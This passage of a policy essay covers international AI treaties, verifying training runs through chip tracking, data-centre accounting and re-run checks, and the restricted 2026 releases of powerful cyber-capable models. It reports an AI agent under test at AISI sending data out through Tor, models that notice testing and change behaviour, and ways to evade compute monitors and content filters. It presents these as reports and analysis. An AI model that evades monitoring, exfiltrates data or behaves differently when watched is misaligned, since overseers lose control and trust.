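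This works only if existing models are not yet too dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments will also have to control its use, which requires more invasive measures. By the end of 2026, AI models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, so this condition may no longer hold for some dangers.

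An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before any run in the middle range. Each country would also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the staff would have to give both countries all the information they received.

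Lack of expertise is hardly a problem when these two countries check each other, since each has engineers who can read the other's training code. Each can also demand the same access it grants, as in the Soviet-American missile treaties. Scher and colleagues also mention that the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

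The other members would depend heavily on China and the United States. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in Texas. The Council would also decide whether a country had broken the agreement, apparently under the same rule. Baruch objected in 1946 to giving violators this kind of veto. The Council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

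The draft gives outsiders two powers that do not depend on the Council. Employees could report violations despite any non-disclosure agreement, and members would have to offer them asylum. Any member with credible evidence of a violation could also take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres, and the others would promise not to treat these as aggression. Kenya could in principle use this clause against the United States. In practice only the other superpower could, and it would still risk a war despite the treaty.

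Scher and colleagues admit that such an agreement could help authoritarian governments, since it involves tracking chips and watching researchers. They reply that without it, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. That comparison is fair if a company is close to building it. If superintelligence is much further off, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

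The ban also postpones the question of who should build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious, globally monitored development project as one condition for lifting the ban. Governments would still have to decide who controls that project, though they might know more about AI by then and be less rushed.

### Whose orders the AI follows

Emery-Xu and colleagues see two obvious dangers in giving one body a monopoly. The body might seize power, or one state might take it over and shut out the rest. They hope the body would be harmless by itself because it would have no armed forces, just as a scientific agency with a warhead would have no missile to deliver it.

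This may be too comforting, because a sufficiently advanced AI could help to design the missile. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that a company whose AI pulled far ahead of all others could keep it private and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. An international body with such an AI could presumably do the same.

The same post describes a quieter way to take power, in which the developer trains its AI to obey the company's chief executive and then sells it to the police and the army. Officials might not notice until their orders conflicted with the chief executive's. If no other AI were good enough to check this one, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Keeping several companies at the same level would help, but a close race leaves less time for safety work. A monopoly ends the race but leaves no second AI to do the checking.

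Publishing more information may not be enough to let outsiders check advanced AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, beginning with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts hardly better than untrained volunteers, and its maker keeps the method as a trade secret. If a court forced the company to publish the method, any statistician could assess it. Frontier models, by contrast, can notice that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve that problem. The ratings of the six cases are one person's judgement, and Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis. Another explanation is that the strongest models have the weakest institutions overseeing them.

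Checking whether a finished model is loyal is a very difficult property check. Outsiders have a better chance of catching someone making it disloyal, because that person has to write instructions or training data and then run them on the body's computers. If inspectors from rival countries had to approve the code and data beforehand, as in MIRI's draft, a conspirator would have to get past all of them. The inspectors would need expertise, but they would be looking for something a person did instead of trying to infer the finished AI's goals. They could still miss a few harmful examples among trillions of words, and there would be no sabotage to find if the AI developed goals that nobody had intended.

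### Countries with no key and no missile

Poorer countries would have the least control over any of these bodies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect them to hesitate to trust rich countries with so much power. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC would be open to every country and would share its benefits fairly. If it found a cure for a disease, for instance, telling other countries about it would cost almost nothing. They also point out that poorer countries have little influence over AI companies today, so even a little influence over MAGIC could be an improvement.

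But they suggest broad membership in the ban and narrow membership in the research. Most countries would therefore give up building advanced AI immediately in return for a promise of later benefits, which is close to the bargain that non-nuclear states accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise would be easier to enforce if MAGIC needed something from these countries. Belfield mentions two possible sources of bargaining power, their training data and the risk that misuse of AI in a poor country could also harm rich ones, but says the question needs more research.

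*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that medium-sized countries, which it calls "bridge powers", pool their resources and train frontier models together. These countries have researchers, data and computing centres, but none can afford to stay at the frontier alone. If they buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data or cut them off, but if they avoid it, they fall behind.

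It is hard to tell whether the partnership could catch up. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and the European Union had 5%. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, roughly what the European Union has committed to the facilities they hope the partnership can use. They argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that clever methods can partly make up for less computing power. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers work in, or come from, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for American laboratories, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

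The plan would give the checkers the knowledge they lack by having them build the technology themselves. Engineers who had trained a frontier model could judge an American company's safety claims much better than officials who had only read about one. But the plan would also add a holder, and the argument for exclusive authority assumes that more holders mean more danger. If two holders each have an independent 1% chance of misusing the technology in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse is about 2%. A third holder with the same 1% chance raises this to about 3%. Adding the third holder would make the world safer only if its scrutiny and competition brought each holder's chance below about 0.67%. It might just as easily intensify the race and raise the chance for all three.

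The partnership would not be fully independent either. Abecassis and colleagues assume it could keep buying advanced chips. American companies sell many of these, so the US government could slow the partnership by banning the sales. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, the partnership could respond by withholding machines and parts that those companies need. Each side could then delay the other's next generation of AI, even without understanding the other's current systems.

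## Checking AI training through chips and data centres

A ban on training the most advanced AI models is only useful if other countries can tell when somebody breaks it. Countries that have never trained such a model can do part of the checking, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity.

Proposed limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations for a single model. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a realistic figure for useful work during training is 4 × 10^14. On 10,000 of these chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes

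10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days. On 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. A cheat therefore has to choose between a site that outsiders have most of a year to notice and a much bigger one that could finish within a month, perhaps before other governments have agreed on what to do.

### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out the smallest site that outsiders can detect. The main clue is the cooling equipment. The table combines their descriptions with the arithmetic above.

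| H100 chips | Power | What the site looks like | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large and difficult to conceal | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big water chillers beside a fairly small building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 290 days |

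A limit of 10^26 is much easier to police than the 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty, because someone could reach 10^24 in less than a year with a single container of chips.

Satellites can spot most data centres of 10 MW or more without the host country's help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all the smaller ones. However, the sample included only four smaller ones, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

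Epoch AI, a research organisation that does not train frontier models, used public information (permits, company documents and satellite images) to locate the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. 1% of those million chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

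New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they use, so inspectors at a few factories could record every chip before it leaves. The owner could later prove roughly where a chip is by having it answer a coded question from a server at a known location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the question and answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

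*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify the location, buyers and uses of exported chips. These methods would take about a year to introduce.

### Accounting for declared data centres

Most AI chips are in data centres that their owners openly acknowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides inspectors' work into two tasks: establishing that declared computing is what the owner claims, and establishing that there is no undeclared computing.

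Nuclear inspectors face the same two tasks. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. For example, nuclear plants have to give the agency a complete list of their nuclear material, and data centres could list all their chips, servers and network equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating. A public database of news, company announcements, research papers and shipping records gets a high one because independent researchers could build it without permission.

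These ratings are one author's judgement, but it makes sense that tools are easier to introduce when they don't need the holder's consent. The IAEA updates such a database twice a day. Its analysts compare the contents with what governments declare and what inspectors find, so a government that lies has to keep its declaration consistent with both the database and the inspectors' findings.

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a data centre still need to know what the chips are doing. Electricity use provides some evidence, because large training runs draw high, steady power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from workloads such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

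Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the cables instead. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. The owner could connect 128 chips to one another with fast links and give the group only a slow link to the outside. Such groups could run existing models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need access to the building and some knowledge of networks to check this, but would not have to see any code.

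### Re-running a sample of the work

If a treaty permits some large runs, inspectors have to find out what each run did. Many later proposals draw on a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the AI model that is in the chip's memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data.
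2. The owner keeps these copies, along with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random selection of chips, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the records of a training run that led to it, and the inspectors re-run parts of that training to test the records.

The moments in step 1 must be random because an owner who knew them could load a harmless model just beforehand.

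A fairly small inspectorate could cover the whole world, since a large run uses many chips and inspectors need to examine only one of them to detect it. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each examined 1,000 a year, this would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would require examining about 30 times as many chips.

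These figures are for catching a run within 30 days of its end. By then the model exists and its owner may have copied it. To catch a run while it is under way, inspectors would have to look for a fraction of the forbidden amount, which takes more inspections.

In step 4, repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original. It also would not give a clear answer, because random choices and small rounding errors in training mean that two honest runs end with different models. Short stretches are much more predictable, so inspectors can start from one of the owner's saved versions, repeat a few training steps with the same data and compare the result with the next saved version.

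Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching fabricated records this way. If a share s of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 1% of the segments are false, inspectors who make 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false segment, regardless of the length of the run. But if the cheat needs to falsify only one segment in a thousand, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

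The checker therefore needs far less computing power than the holder. If a run of 10^26 operations consists of a million equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^22 operations, which 1,000 H100s can do in about 21 hours. This might well be within the budget of a country that could never afford the original run.

The owner must commit to the records before learning which segments the inspectors will choose. The method also assumes that false records fail the test, but Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a cheat can construct passing records with less computation than honest training requires. Their own system adds a statistical test, for which the checker trains a separate model to learn what honest training looks like. Checking then takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one complete training run, so a country that cannot train a frontier model would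 be unable to do it. In their experiments, re-running the chosen segments caught most of the cheating, so a checker with less computing power might be able to skip the statistical test. But their models had at most 500,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the leading models are roughly a million times larger.

AI companies will not let foreign inspectors take away their data and half-trained models, so the re-running would have to happen in a neutral data centre that both sides guard and that releases only the verdict, much like the information barriers for warheads. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A cryptographic proof could in principle replace this data centre, but according to *OVIG* (2026) such proofs still need too much computation for routine training of large models.

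Once inspectors have confirmed the declared jobs, they can subtract the computing those jobs used from the data centre's total to see how much is left over. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million. If the confirmed jobs account for 95% of the year's chip-days, the remaining 1.8 million are too few for a secret run of that size, but enough for six runs of 10^25 operations.

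### A chip that both sides can trust

Inspectors could skip much of this work if they could rely on the chips' own records. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which keep data secret even from the machine's operator and produce signed statements about the software the chip is running. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that the makers' security models don't cover physical attacks, and a government that controls the building could tamper with the chips inside it.

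*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stronger approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In a typical design, each AI chip gets a companion processor inside a sealed enclosure. The companion can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Enclosures that can resist tampering by a well-funded state may take longer, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports estimates of 18 months to four years.

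It is also unclear who should make the companion processor. As with the information barriers for warheads, each side would suspect a device made by the other of leaking secrets or overlooking violations. Examining the finished processor in a laboratory may not resolve those suspicions. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of a cutting-edge chip, and that any technique for doing so would probably destroy it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The Princeton warhead experiment avoided this problem by using bubble detectors that contained no electronics,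 but such detectors cannot check AI training.

Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices, for instance on network cables. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival countries could make them together in an older factory. Cankaya's paper, which MIRI published in June 2026, tries to do without any shared chip:

1. Whenever data passes between the AI chips and the outside world, a glass splitter copies the signal, and a device that the inspectors trust computes hashes of it.
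2. A second splitter sends those hashes to the owner as well, who computes them independently and confirms that nothing else is leaving the building.
3. The owner's equipment re-sends the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or colour. The inspectors' device gets a copy, to make sure that the owner has not changed the hashes.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed facility, where each side's own computers repeat the work. A result comes out only if the two sets of computers agree.

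Each side relies only on its own chips. The shared parts are simple optical components that either side can examine under a microscope.

The design still has weaknesses. The inspectors' device could leak a secret one bit at a time by deliberately failing, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. A mismatch may also be accidental, for instance if a cosmic ray has flipped a bit, and an owner who expects others to excuse mismatches has less reason to fear them. On the forum LessWrong, where a version of the paper appeared as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objected that the inspectors must first know about every data centre. The reply was that this is true, but more a political problem than a technical one.

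Records that depend on hashes and signatures are also less reliable against an opponent who is good at breaking cryptography.

### How close this is to working

Harack and colleagues compare what governments could verify now with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. To make the task hard, they assume that developers can spread training across many small sites, that training methods improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. They conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so within a few years. Governments can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. Checks on AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even after five years.

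Scher and Thiergart assume opponents with the budgets of states, and think most methods need years of development. They are still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often do without the missing technology. In the extreme case, the owner can switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it, but then nobody can use them.

Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have made much more progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, and a country needs little AI expertise to protect a foreign engineer who reports a secret project. Nobody knows how well this would work against a small group of loyal employees.

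Some of the software exists. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that records a fingerprint of a model at every training step and re-runs random steps. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and on the largest it lengthened training by at most 19%. They built it to help researchers prove claims about their models, so most of its users want it to work, unlike a government trying to cheat. The delay would also be long at the frontier, since 19% of a 290-day run is 55 days.

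A hardware trial is at an earlier stage and has no results yet. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's plan to fit monitoring devices to 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The devices will record where the chips are, how much work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will organise attacks on the system without showing Lucid the attack plan in advance, and will publish the results even if they are bad. The project is due to take 18 months.

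Lucid has an interest in promoting this technology, but it says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. In the data centre with 100,000 chips, 10% of a year's work is 3.65 million chip-days, more than enough to hide a run of 10^26 operations.

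### What the amount of computing leaves out

Apart from the tests for tampering, these are all activity checks. They can show how much someone computed, and perhaps which code and data they used, but they reveal little about whether the resulting model is safe. Shavit points out that training a model for criminal purposes takes the same hardware as training one for the public good. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a training run stayed below a limit, they might not know whether the limit reduces the danger.

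Inspectors could learn more by searching the training data, for example for AI-written text if a treaty restricted training on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes this as possible in principle, but the methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready. A neutral data centre could also let inspectors test a finished model while confirming that it is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that this would not help much with many important questions, because the science of testing models is immature.

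Activity checks are more useful for keeping others from building advanced AI than for restraining an authorised holder, which would be running large jobs in huge data centres anyway. Outsiders could still enforce a rule such as "no run above 10^27 operations without approval" if they could inspect those data centres.

### When fewer chips are enough

AI training gets easier to hide as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four years at the lower rate, or in a little over one year at the higher rate. A 290-day training run would then fit in a single container instead of needing a site with cooling towers.

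Developers could also spread a training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that this wastes some computing and so requires more chips in total, making a good chip register harder to evade. But newer methods can combine different kinds of chips, so a developer could supplement its registered chips with old, unregistered ones.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argued in August 2026 that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He lists 15 ways this could happen. For example, governments might lose track of the chips, or economies might come to depend so heavily on AI that voters reject any limits. He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, and three of those involve someone creating or releasing a dangerous model.

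Such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its developer could offer to delete it, but could not prove that no copies remain. The files of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can tell where the point of no return is. This argument is hard to test, since the lack of a clear warning sign becomes a reason to act, and it would have supported the same advice several years ago. The evidence on chips is mixed. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Some of his recommendations, such as a register of chips, would also help governments enforce rules much milder than a halt.

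Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and letting them rent computing time in large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to count, but a small country that wanted to re-run part of an American or Chinese training run might then have to rent the chips from the company it was checking.

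## Restricted release of the strongest AI models in 2026

Chip registers and satellite photographs do little to control who uses a dangerous AI model once somebody has trained it. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, largely decided for themselves who could use their models that can break into computer networks. In June the American government overruled one of them and took two of its models off the market for nearly three weeks.

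### One model under two names

On 7 April Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

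Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before criminals or hostile governments had a similar model, and offered up to $100 million of free usage. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined in June.

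On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It had built new filters in the meantime.

By November the company was offering one model as two products, Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automatic filters detect requests to Fable for dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology and pass many of them to an older, weaker model. Mythos users get looser filters for the kind of work Anthropic has approved. Someone who gets past Fable's filters is in effect using Mythos, so public safety depends on the filters at least as much as on which organisations get Mythos.

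### Who gets approved

Organisations that want to use Mythos for security work apply to Anthropic. The table shows the three levels of access in its *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
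| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | No target |

An individual applicant must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house red team must provide evidence of its security programme and its members' skills, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level of access. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what approved users do with the model so that it can look for misuse.

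An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an applicant. The company considers whether a government could force the applicant to share its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but a bank's security team cannot do much about its country's laws.

A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic mentions no outside body that hears appeals, so it appears to review its own refusals. It can also withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A committee of outside scientists approves each project at the two smallpox laboratories, whereas Anthropic approves its users itself, and the only outsider with a named role is the US government. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body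 might eventually be the best place for such work, but in October it moved the members into its own programme.

Access to these models is commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets security researchers before giving them its less restricted models. Two of the original Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over competitors that Anthropic did not choose.

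Anthropic has found one way to share the benefits without vetting so many applicants. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. A security product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested repair, so the customer cannot ask for an attack. This seems safer than direct access, though a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would still be valuable to an attacker.

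### What British testers could confirm

The case for restricting Mythos depends on whether the model is as dangerous as Anthropic said, and a company has an interest in making its product sound powerful. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested that claim in April. It used The Last Ones, a simulated company network it had built, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

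Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two new OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) gives the numbers in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

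| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate is very probably above 78%. The head of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Some standard Windows defences were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and an error in the network's setup gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. However, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

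Both tests are property checks that suit a checker who cannot build the technology. AISI needs people who can build a difficult network, but it has never had to train a frontier model. A model's success on that network is hard to fake. Failure is less informative, because the developer could have submitted a weakened model or the testers might not have found the best way to use it.

AISI also needs the developers' cooperation. As a trusted partner, it can switch off filters that ordinary users cannot. This means the checker also has a dangerous tool. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff traced the traffic to the AI agent they were testing.

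OpenAI had already placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber risk when it released the model in November. OpenAI defines this level partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. It had tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before the release, but the public did not see the results until 1 December. The results also don't show how well the safeguards work when they are on, which matters most for a model that anyone can buy.

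### Counting the repairs

Anthropic justified its exclusive control of Mythos partly by the repairs that the restricted release would make possible. Outsiders can count some of these repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reviews the ledger's 2 November version. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's entries.

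| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| **Total in the ledger** | **7,349** |

About 0.6% of the 37,966 findings Anthropic reported were marked as fixed. That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of the findings were unconfirmed. In October Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, about 4% were marked as fixed, which is still very few after seven months.

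The ledger is also incomplete. VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without the fixes appearing in the ledger. The company also rarely updates the ledger, which went unchanged from 22 May until early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the number of confirmed repairs had risen to 629 by 30 November, though some of the increase may be repairs that were recorded late.

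VulnCheck's sharper criticism is about the quality of the reports. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19. Curl is a single project and may not be typical. Even so, the volunteers who maintain such software have to read every report, including the wrong ones.

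VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that defenders repaired the flaws before anyone could use them, and the count doesn't show which.

Anthropic published hashes of the details of flaws that were still unrepaired in April. When it later reveals the details, anyone can confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaws at the time by checking that the details match the hashes. The hashes are good evidence for each flaw they cover, but they do not show how many other flaws exist or how serious those are.

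### Nineteen days off the market

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued in April that the public may be relieved when a company uses good judgement, but that depending on that judgement does not protect it. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, and no regulator or government could have forced it to. European law obliges developers to reduce serious risks but does not specify by how much. California and New York require companies to disclose what their models can do, but give regulators no power to halt a release.

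In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, less than two months after the claim that no government could have stopped the company. Early that month President Trump had signed what CyberScoop calls a scaled-back executive order on AI security. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer.

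Export controls normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and officials can enforce them without knowing how to train a model. Fable runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so Anthropic could turn it off as soon as the government insisted. In the deterrence formula, L is large for a company that earns its money by selling access to models it hosts, and the response time is short, at least until the government depends on the model.

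Knowing when to use this power takes more skill. Thirty days is enough time to run a test like Zero Energy, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but too little to create one, since the network took five months to build. A government that wants to judge new models has to keep preparing tests for abilities that no model has yet, and the best models may still pass a new test on their first attempt. Even a good test of hacking ability isn't enough to decide whether to stop a release, because officials would also have to test the safeguards. OpenAI released the Astra models even though they reached the "Critical" level, arguing that safeguards would control the danger.

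Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the government used its power well. Anthropic's product page shows that customers lost access to Fable 5 and later regained it, but gives no reason. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding information about the government's testing framework in early November. Without published criteria, companies cannot predict which models the government will stop, and the public cannot tell whether a stop was justified or political. That distinction matters more because the administration was openly at odds with Anthropic, as Just Security noted in April. The government also helps decide who gets the highest level of access to Mythos, and its intelligence agencies have their own uses for hacking tools.

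Congress could demand the criteria, and a company could challenge an order in court, although American judges usually defer to the executive on national security. Just Security proposes a more open version of the same power, in which a regulator tests each model before release and can pause it if it exceeds a threshold already set in law. California's law already sets such a threshold, at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but uses it only to decide what companies must report. If the threshold were public, outsiders could at least ask whether the regulator had applied it consistently. Writing one would be difficult, because the regulator would have to predict harm from a model that nobody has used yet.

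### How long the lead lasts

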